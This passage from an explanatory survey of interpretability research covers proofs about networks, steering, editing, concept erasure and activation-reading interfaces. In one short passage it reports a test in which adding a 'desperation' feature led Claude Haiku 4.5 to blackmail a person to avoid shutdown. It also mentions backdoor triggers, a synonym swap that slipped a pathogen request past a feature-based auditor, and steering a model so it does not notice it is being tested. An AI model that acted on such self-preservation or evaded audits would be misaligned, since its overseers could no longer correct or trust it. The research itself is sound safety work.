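The 2024 study also applied its approach to 604 more networks that handled lists of other lengths. Later work on group operations, a family of algebra tasks that includes modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. In all these cases, people wrote each proof by hand for one task and one kind of network.

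*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate that step. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. A proof can follow the gap between the real activations and the reconstruction from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible gap at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

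where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error it adds. The trouble is the multiplication. If every $K_l$ were 2, an error in the first layer could grow about a thousandfold over the next ten.

Part of $\tau_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. They used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The strongest feature's share of the total at a typical neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but the bounds for the whole model were still vacuous, meaning they excluded nothing. The story-writing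 model is far larger than those that find the largest number, but tiny compared with deployed systems.

### Estimating what a proof cannot reach

Worst-case reasoning fails here because it assumes that unexplained errors combine in the most damaging way. If 100 errors each push an answer up or down by 1, the worst total is 100, but if they are independent, the typical total is about 10. For future work, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with "heuristic" ones based on the typical case. They cite work by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason not to.

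The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs study, has built a research programme around this idea. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification to check that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. The explanations would be mathematical objects instead of sentences, so a computer could calculate an estimate from them.

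The appeal of estimating failure rates from a model's internal structure is clearest for rare failures. A model might produce a dangerous output only when two internal conditions hold together, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in 100 million, and 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. A structural estimate could still detect the risk, because each condition is common enough to study separately. But if one unusual phrase triggers both conditions, as could happen with a planted backdoor, the true rate could be as high as one in 10,000, and an estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of 10,000.

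Such an estimate can be too high or too low, so it is not a guarantee. Its reliability depends on the explanation including every connection that matters. Researchers can compare these estimates with observed frequencies when failures are common enough to count, but a close match would be only indirect evidence that the estimates for much rarer failures are accurate.

### Verifying one neighbourhood at a time

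Computer scientists proved properties of neural networks long before anyone tried to do so with mechanistic explanations. Most of that work concerns local robustness, meaning that a network's answer stays the same for every input in a small region around a given one. A verifier represents the region as a geometric shape, calculates a shape that contains everything the next layer could produce from it, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. The shapes have to be simple, so they usually also contain values the network can never produce. For example, if two paths through a network both compute $x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each path gives a range of $-2$ to 2 for the difference.

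Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied these tools to the networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer using a small number of active features. They first attacked these networks with paraphrases. In one case, swapping in a synonym changed the topic of the most active features from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture, so an auditor relying on those features would have let a dangerous request through.

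Across five model families, replacing a single word could activate quite different features in the stand-in. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after fell to 0.27 at the worst layer, equivalent to sharing eight or nine of the 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. Some of the change may be legitimate, since the language model itself may process the two sentences differently. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

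Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the gap between GPT-2's own computation and the stand-in's, taking each layer separately. They could prove bounds, but these grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features there mean much. Attacks found actual gaps that grew in the same way, so loose bounds don't fully explain the trend. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of the objective cut that bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove survival under the paraphrases for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

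None of this work has produced a verified language model. Verifiers cannot yet track a region of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built a new region at each layer from the activations of sampled paraphrases. An unsampled paraphrase could produce activations outside the region, and the proof would not cover it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a bounded neighbourhood around a single input, and can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout that neighbourhood. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every possible input, but only for toy networks. The work on language models covers a small region and usually only one component.

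### A proof covers only what someone wrote down

Before these results, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others made a more ambitious proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argued that developers of powerful systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees based on three components: a model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable argument that the system meets the specification. Interpretability is one possible source of such an argument, and Gross and colleagues cite the proposal as a reason to want compact proofs. But proving things about a network solves only part of the problem, because the world model and the specification also have to be right.

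The specification for finding the largest number fits on one line. Gross and colleagues note that their theorem works for any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Many things people want from a language model, such as not giving dangerous medical advice, have none. In the study of patient messages described earlier, physicians had to judge each of the 400 cases. A developer could train a classifier on such judgements and then prove that the model never produces a reply the classifier flags, but the proof would not rule out dangerous replies that the classifier misses.

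A precise specification can also be the wrong one. Ladner and Althoff give the example of a stand-in network whose safe-looking features are active for every input. A verifier could prove that these features are perfectly stable under paraphrase, but they would reveal nothing about the model. The researchers therefore also require the stand-in's output to stay close to the model's. They noticed the gap because they could imagine a useless network with stable features, but no procedure guarantees that people will think of all such cases.

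Like the fidelity certificates in the previous section, a guaranteed accuracy does not show which inputs the model fails on, and it covers only the declared distribution. For systems that act in the world, a guarantee also depends on the world model used in the proof. A proof that a controller keeps the pressure in a simulated chemical plant below a limit applies to the real plant only to the extent that the simulation is accurate. For a chatbot, the world model would have to cover what users do with its answers.

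### Whether large models have short explanations

A more basic objection is that large models may have no explanation short enough to be useful. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, a far smaller model should have been able to produce that behaviour. Shortening the description means dropping exceptions, and many of the risks lie in those exceptions. The essay compares AI models to weather systems, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules.

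It also cites the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla does one task, and found components that worked less well when the question format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

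The argument about size is convincing against the hope of explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but it is weaker against proofs. A computer checks a proof, so it could be gigabytes long without anyone having to hold it in mind. The proof also has to explain only the property in question. A model's knowledge of geography might take up a great deal of space and have no bearing on whether the model can leak a password. Still, the argument is right that exceptions are the problem, and the compact proofs provide some evidence for this. Even for a one-layer network, shorter explanations left more cases unaccounted for, and the guarantee fell from 95% to 70% and below.

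The essay instead recommends working with patterns across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which its author helped to develop. This may well be the better way to change behaviour, but it does not provide the missing guarantee. A developer who steers a model this way still has to test how often the steering fails, and those tests have the same limits as the team's 10,000 clean trials.

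### Networks built to be explained

Another possible reply is to accept the objection for ordinary models and train different ones. Barez and colleagues group several such methods under "interpretability by design". One is to train a transformer with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others and the circuit for a task can be small enough to trace in full. In a concept bottleneck, the network must first predict a list of named concepts, such as "fever" or "chest pain", and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. This final step is easy to inspect, but a proof about it does not show that the network recognises chest pain correctly. The list of concepts may also omit something important.

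Some researchers design their methods around proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims to verify claims about small circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared domain. Researchers translate the circuit into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either proves the claim or returns an input on which it fails. After attempts to find such circuits in trained models ran into trouble, the work's main lesson was "we build the object we can verify". *BlockCert* (2025) instead divides a transformer into blocks, attaches a certificate to the extracted version of each block, and combines the certificates into one for the whole model.

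Making a network easier to read in one place can make it harder to read in another. Changing the activation function, for instance, can increase the share of neurons that people find easy to interpret but may hide other features more deeply. Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing circuits in a model's own components do not yet work on frontier models, so researchers rely on stand-ins. A sparse model helps an operator who already runs a dense one only if someone can show that the two behave alike.

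### The claim that ordinary networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in a much more optimistic reply that ordinary networks were readable all along. His essay argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata concluded that it detects a pointed, V-like shape, which also explains why it responds to foxes and flames.

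Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to a neuron's role branching out during training, which he calls recursive generalisation. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main role. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

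The comparison with earlier work is less dramatic than it looks. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, and thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and finds that several of its examples still look mixed. If "pointed things" counts as a single meaning, a patient investigator might find one for almost any neuron. A stricter test would be to write the description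 first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new inputs.

Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the essay calls its figures the result of "preliminary audits" and its graph of a trillion-parameter model "a hand-picked slice", and that full audits at that scale had not begun. A technical companion paper was still to come when the essay appeared. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells its expertise in reading neural networks. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Other researchers can check the part of the claim about Qwen3-32B because that model is open, though doing the same for the largest open models takes a great deal of computing power.

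Even if the figures hold up, they concern individual neurons, and a bound on behaviour depends on how neurons act together. In 2024, a writer on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread asked how understanding a model's pieces could lead to understanding the whole. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as more neurons are understood, because each neuron's meaning constrains the possible meanings of its neighbours. That could speed up the search for mechanisms considerably. But anyone making a worst-case guarantee would still have to assume the most damaging behaviour from the 2% to 4% of neurons that nobody understands, and from the weaker responses that a description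 of a neuron's main job leaves out.

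## Experiments that change a model from the inside

No proof yet covers a whole language model, so anyone who alters one has to measure the effect. The study of patient messages tested one steering direction on one model. Larger experiments compare many concepts and methods, which gives a better idea of when knowing a model's internals helps to change its behaviour.

### Steering, removing and editing

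To steer a model with $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, researchers have to choose the layer, the token positions and the strength $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too small, the output doesn't visibly change. If it is too large, the activations are far from any that occurred in training and the model produces incoherent text, often one word repeated.

Removal takes a direction out instead. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

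$$\tilde h = h - (v^\top h)\,v,$$

which leaves the activations with no component along $v$. The size of this change depends on the input. Activations that had nothing along $v$ stay as they were, whereas steering shifts every input by the same amount. Researchers can also remove a whole component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average over many texts.

Model editing changes the weights. ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. Its input is a key $k$, the pattern of neuron activity for a subject such as Paris, and its output is information about that subject. In simplified form, an editor who wants to add $u$ to the output for Paris makes the update

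$$W' = W + \frac{u k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Now $W'k = Wk + u$, as intended. But the output for any other key $q$ also changes, by $u$ times $k^\top q / k^\top k$. If the key for Marseille is as long as the key for Paris and has a cosine of 0.3 with it, the output for Marseille changes by 30% of $u$. ROME limits these unintended changes by using statistics on how keys vary in ordinary text.

When researchers report that such a change "works", they may mean any of four things:

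1. The target behaviour changes on the kind of examples they used to build the intervention.
2. It also changes on new inputs, such as other phrasings or another system prompt.
3. The model's other abilities survive.
4. The change lasts when someone trains the model further.

One of these can hold without the others, and few experiments measure all four. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six measures for any intervention: whether it can bring the behaviour to a chosen level, whether reversing its sign reverses the effect, how the effect grows with strength, whether feedback can guide adjustments, what else changes, and whether it works on held-out inputs. The list omits survival through further training. When testing on held-out inputs, evaluators can either reuse the whole intervention or keep its location and refit the strengths. An intervention that passes only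 after refitting acts in a useful place but needs recalibrating for each new use.

### The price of a stronger push

In 2024 much of the evidence for steering consisted of striking single examples. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues made one of the first systematic comparisons of steering methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). They tested sparse autoencoders, linear probes and two "lenses", which apply the model's final conversion into tokens at an earlier layer, so that each feature corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. They tried to steer answers to 210 open-ended prompts towards ten topics, including yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and counted an attempt as successful if the topic's word appeared. Another language model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with those of human raters (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model).

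Stronger edits raised the success rate until it levelled off, but they also made the text less coherent. The lenses reached success rates of about 50% and 60% with coherence still near normal. The other methods did worse, and asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods. Under moderate steering, one model wrote that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was "a yoga class in a tree". At the highest strengths, the text was just repetition.

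The probes in this experiment had classified every test example correctly for all topics and models, but they steered poorly. Bad labels hurt the sparse autoencoders' results. A feature labelled as references to coffee could actually respond to beans, so raising it produced mentions of coffee only some of the time. The comparison favours the lenses because their features are words and the test counts words. On harder targets (religious speech, gendered language and French), no method was reliable across models, and prompting again generally did better.

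These are now historical results on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, extended the comparison to 500 concepts and included fine-tuning, using versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept ($c$), on following the instruction ($i$) and on fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

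$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any part is 0. A fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore earns nothing. The team tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
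| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. For detection, prompting meant asking a language model to rate how strongly the concept was present.

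Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but close to the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose sparse autoencoder features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Prompting gained the most from a larger model, with its score rising from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger, while the scores for steering with a difference of averages or a sparse autoencoder hardly changed. If that pattern continues, the gap between prompting and these two methods would be wider on today's far larger models. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

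The low scores for sparse autoencoders depend partly on how researchers choose features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting. Requiring labelled examples also removes some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which is that they can find features nobody had thought to label.

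If prompting works better, steering needs another justification. One is that users can persuade a model to ignore instructions in its prompt, but they cannot directly remove a vector that the operator adds to the activations. *AxBench* does not test this, because its instructions are ordinary requests and nobody tries to undo the steering. It is therefore good evidence about how well methods add a concept to an answer, but weak evidence about how well they suppress a behaviour that a determined user is trying to elicit.

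### The same vector, opposite effects

An average score can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at each input separately. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's character and behaviour, such as whether it accepts correction or prefers immediate rewards. For each dataset, they calculated the average difference in activations between options that show the trait and options that do not, then added this vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.

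Their measure starts from the gap between the model's raw scores for the two options,

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the option that shows the trait. They plotted $m$ against strength and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector pushes the right way, and a negative slope means that it backfires.

Steerability varied widely in every dataset, and in several of them the vector backfired on almost half of the inputs. Suppose steerability is 3 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. The average is 1, so the vector looks successful even though it backfires on half of the inputs.

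Part of the variation was unrelated to the trait. For some datasets, steering worked much better when the desired option was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B. This happened even though the researchers had randomised the labels, so balancing the data was not enough to prevent it. Much of the remaining variation was unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also tested each vector in new settings by changing the system prompt or the user's message. Vectors that worked well in the original setting tended to work in the new one, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for operators, who typically want steering to produce behaviour the model does not show by itself.

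The models in that study, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion, are several generations old, and multiple-choice answers are a narrow kind of behaviour. Later work has made the unreliability somewhat more predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two properties of the training activations that correlate with success. One is how clearly the positive and negative examples form separate clusters. The other is how well the individual examples agree on a direction,

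$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, v),$$

where $d_i$ is the difference in activations for example $i$ and $v$ is the steering vector, their average. If the differences point all over the place, the average describes none of them well. An operator can compute both quantities before using a vector and reject the worst ones. But they describe the vector's training data, so they give no warning about a particular new input on which it will backfire.

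### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, ROME's procedure of disrupting the input and restoring activations. For a prompt about the Space Needle, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and noise added to the landmark's name brings this down to 0.001. The tracing effect of a few neighbouring layers is the share of the lost probability that returns when the researchers restore them:

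$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.6, the effect at those layers would be about 0.65. The measure of editing was how far the probability of a false answer rose after ROME inserted it, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, when it should have been positive if location mattered. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

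ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even in a task designed to resemble it as closely as possible.

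They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, so an editor could change a fact in many places besides its current location. The small XOR networks similarly had more than one valid explanation. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the information is, but that doesn't determine the best place to intervene. The team warns against generalizing the result to larger models, other methods or knowledge that doesn't fit into one short sentence.

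More recent work on single features instead of whole layers has had more encouraging results. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic examined features that look alike but act differently. When asked the colour of grass, a model activates two features that both respond to green things and promote the word "green". Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

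The researchers then used the weights between features, and statistics on how often features are active together, to find which later features each of the two influences. The feature that had shown no effect feeds into features for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. So they asked the model for the hex value of green while suppressing that feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Knowing the mechanism let them predict an effect that the usual descriptions of the feature did not include.

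To test whether this holds more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature could steer the answer to a given prompt. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rank the candidates, and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means that the right feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it was given the texts that activate each feature most, 0.446 when it was also given the tokens that each feature promotes, and 0.355 when the downstream connections were added as well. In a group of four, adding the connections would improve the right feature's average rank from about 2.3 to 2.1. The improvement is small and rests on only ten groups, and the team presents it as the kind of early result one would share at a lab meeting.

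The same method picked out one feature from several connected with desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail a person to avoid being shut down, but adding this feature made it do so. None of the other candidates had this effect.

*ObserverBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether an estimate of a mechanism supports a stated intervention. This is more useful to an operator than testing whether the estimate is accurate, since Hase and colleagues' tracing results could be perfectly accurate and still not help anyone choose a layer to edit.

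### Erasing a concept from the weights

Some operators want to remove certain knowledge from a model entirely, such as knowledge about weapons. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) describes an attempt to do this with PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder to edit weights. An MLP's output is a sum $\sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$, where $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights. PISCES edits these vectors.

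1. Find the features that promote or suppress words belonging to the concept, such as Harry Potter, and check them by hand.
2. Use the sparse autoencoder to rewrite every $\mathbf{v}_i$ as a combination of features, and select the vectors in which a concept feature is strong.
3. In the selected vectors, set the concept features to negative values and leave the other features alone.
4. Turn the result back into ordinary vectors and overwrite the old ones.

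The researchers leave the remaining vectors untouched because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs its input exactly, and thousands of small errors would add up.

The researchers erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. For each concept, they asked 50 questions that had not been used for tuning. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and ran a standard test of general knowledge. Finally, they trained each edited model on texts about the concept, after deleting every passage that contained an answer. If the model then answered correctly, it must have kept some of the knowledge.

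In the table, 100 is the score of the unedited model. Each cell gives the figure for Gemma and then for Llama.

| Method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (edits individual facts) | 16 / 25 | 38 / 59 | 57 / 93 | 52 / 101 |
| ELM (fine-tuning) | 15 / 21 | 54 / 71 | 89 / 98 | 85 / 103 |
| RMU (fine-tuning) | 22 / 8 | 77 / 87 | 92 / 99 | 79 / 93 |
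| PISCES | 14 / 8 | 84 / 88 | 97 / 99 | 52 / 65 |

On Llama, RMU and PISCES are practically tied in the first three columns, but retraining brought back nearly everything RMU had erased and considerably less of what PISCES had erased. The first three columns don't show this difference, which is the clearest reason to test durability separately. On Gemma, MEMIT's figure after retraining looks as good as PISCES's, but MEMIT had also destroyed over 40% of the model's general knowledge, and that damage may explain why little came back.

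PISCES did not remove the knowledge completely. Retraining restored about 43% of the accuracy lost to the edit on Gemma and about 63% on Llama. The retraining texts contained no answers, so PISCES had suppressed at least some of the knowledge rather than deleted it. That knowledge may remain in the attention heads, which PISCES does not edit.

Success also depended on finding good features. The model lost more accuracy on concepts that had features clearly representing them, such as golf and baseball (correlation −0.72 across the eleven concepts). Uranium had no such features, and the method worked less well on it. This is a drawback for safety, where developers are more likely to need to remove knowledge of uranium than of golf.

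*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retested PISCES on eight concepts. When the edited models had to write out answers, they got 6.5% right on Gemma and 5.3% on Llama, about the same as with RMU (8.2% and 4.8%). Another method, CRISP, lowered the Gemma score further, to 2.5%. According to the paper, the strength of PISCES is most visible when the model writes its own answer, which is what the method was built to prevent. A model that can no longer write about a subject may still recognise the right answer on a list, so tests for dangerous knowledge should include both written-answer and multiple-choice questions.

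### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Results like these have divided researchers over what the field should aim for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The team later concluded that it had learned little this way, because nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for any particular use. Classifiers built on a few readable features mostly handled unfamiliar data no better than ordinary probes, contrary to the team's expectations, and the results on unlearning were also poor. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful for exploration.

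After publishing negative results in 2025, the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a measurable problem, called a proxy task, on which success would be real evidence of progress towards safer AI, then try the simplest method that might solve it. The team's main example is a pre-release audit in which Anthropic researchers steered a model away from recognising that it was being tested, which required understanding only a small part of the model.

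Leo Gao, who led an influential 2024 study on scaling up sparse autoencoders, defends the ambitious alternative of looking for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, even if this takes many years. He argues that deep understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. A steering vector tuned on one model may be useless for its successor, and researchers can't tell why from the vector alone. Other supporters of basic research add that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will prove useful, and that Newton, for example, could not have justified his work by its applications.

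Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress in any field comes in small steps, and that a large reduction in risk is worth having even if it leaves the deeper problem unsolved. They also allow exploration, provided that researchers regularly test their findings on a concrete task.

A different criticism is that pragmatic interpretability leads researchers away from understanding models. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive. If researchers judge this work only by whether it improves a metric, it has to compete with prompting and fine-tuning, which are faster and cheaper. It will usually lose, as steering did on *AxBench*. The projects that survive will be those that improved the metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. On this view, researchers should decide openly whether they want understanding or performance, because performance is measurable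 and will take priority if the two compete.

The history of sparse autoencoders partly supports each side. Because researchers lacked practical tasks, they improved reconstruction scores for a long time without knowing how useful the improvements were. But a low benchmark score did not reveal what was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen recovered much of the lost performance by asking which features cause the behaviour their labels describe, a question that a team relying only on the 2025 ranking would have had no reason to ask. Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations with different trade-offs, which is probably the sensible view for a funder. An operator who needs a safeguard this year has less choice, because complete circuits for a deployed model don't exist.

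### Debugging within a stated domain

Another proposal, modeled on software debugging, sets a goal between a better score and a complete explanation. Nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, or that a patch removes a fault without breaking certain other functions. Interpretability researchers would aim for similar statements about a language model, each limited to a precisely defined set of inputs $D$.

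The work would have three stages. Researchers first locate the mechanism behind a fault and search $D$ for counterexamples, which are inputs where the fault occurs without the mechanism being active, or the mechanism is active without causing the fault. They then change the mechanism so that the fault disappears throughout $D$ and nothing else in $D$ gets worse. Finally, they use solvers and other formal tools to prove that both results hold for every input in $D$. They might prove, for example, that a certain pathway cannot bypass a safety check unless one specific internal condition holds.

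The proposal allows for a behaviour to have several valid explanations. It requires only a mechanism that is enough to control the behaviour within $D$, not the one true cause, and it relies on the search for counterexamples to expose any alternative route. This answers part of the difficulty Hase and colleagues raised, because an engineer could edit somewhere other than where tracing found the fact, as long as the edit passed the tests that follow.

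By this standard, none of the interventions described above is finished. A steering vector that backfires on some inputs fails at the second stage, even if it works well on average. After PISCES was used to erase a concept, the models could still answer some questions about it and did slightly worse on related ones. The third stage depends on formal tools that so far handle only small circuits or tiny regions of input. Supporters of the proposal expect that developers will have to redesign parts of the transformer, especially attention, before solvers can handle more.

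Defining $D$ may be just as hard. Engineers could list the permitted inputs exactly for a model that fills in forms, but for a chatbot that must not help with uranium enrichment, $D$ would have to include every way of asking for that help, in any language and spread over any number of messages. A proof for a narrower set would still be useful, but the operator would also need a way to recognise requests outside it.

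## Interfaces that answer questions about a model's internal state

Query interfaces are meant for people who don't already know which direction, feature or layer to look at, knowledge that steering, editing and debugging all require. Users type a question in plain language, such as "Does the model think this user is a child?", and a second language model, the reader, answers it based on the activations of the model under study, the target. Researchers have trained the reader to take activations as part of its input.

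In the designs described here, the reader starts as a copy of the target, so the activation vectors in both models have the same number of dimensions. The reader's prompt consists of placeholder tokens followed by the question. The software inserts the target's activations at the placeholders, and the reader then generates its answer as usual.

### Training on questions with known answers

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced this approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They trained the reader on cases where they controlled what the target was doing.

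1. They give the target a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it, for example, to talk like a pirate.
2. They record the target's activations during the conversation. Some recordings cover only the user's message, so the reader never gets activations from the instruction itself.
3. They write questions whose answers follow from the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
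4. They fine-tune the reader until it answers correctly from the activations.

The resulting reader can report personas, instructions and similar properties. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that researchers can build such a training set only where they already know what the activations contain, and have to hope that the reader generalises to everything else. When the team trained readers on the LatentQA data, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The readers also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one reader produced a false story about a memorable brand name.

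A reader can also do well without revealing anything that isn't in the transcript. Activations hold a lot of information about the input text, so the reader could recover the text and infer its answer from it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test designed to rule this out. Researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people, then gave it only a person's name, so the input did not contain details such as their favourite food. LatentQA readers did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

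Activation Oracles are an attempt to make readers more general by training them on a wider mixture of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues combined the LatentQA questions with seven classification datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. They added a task that needs no labels, in which the reader receives the activations from a short stretch of text and predicts the words just before or after it. The full mixture had about a million examples. At each placeholder, the software adds the target's activation $v$ to the reader's own activation $h$:

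$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so the reader can accept activations from different layers without recalibration. The reader therefore receives only an activation's direction, not its original size.

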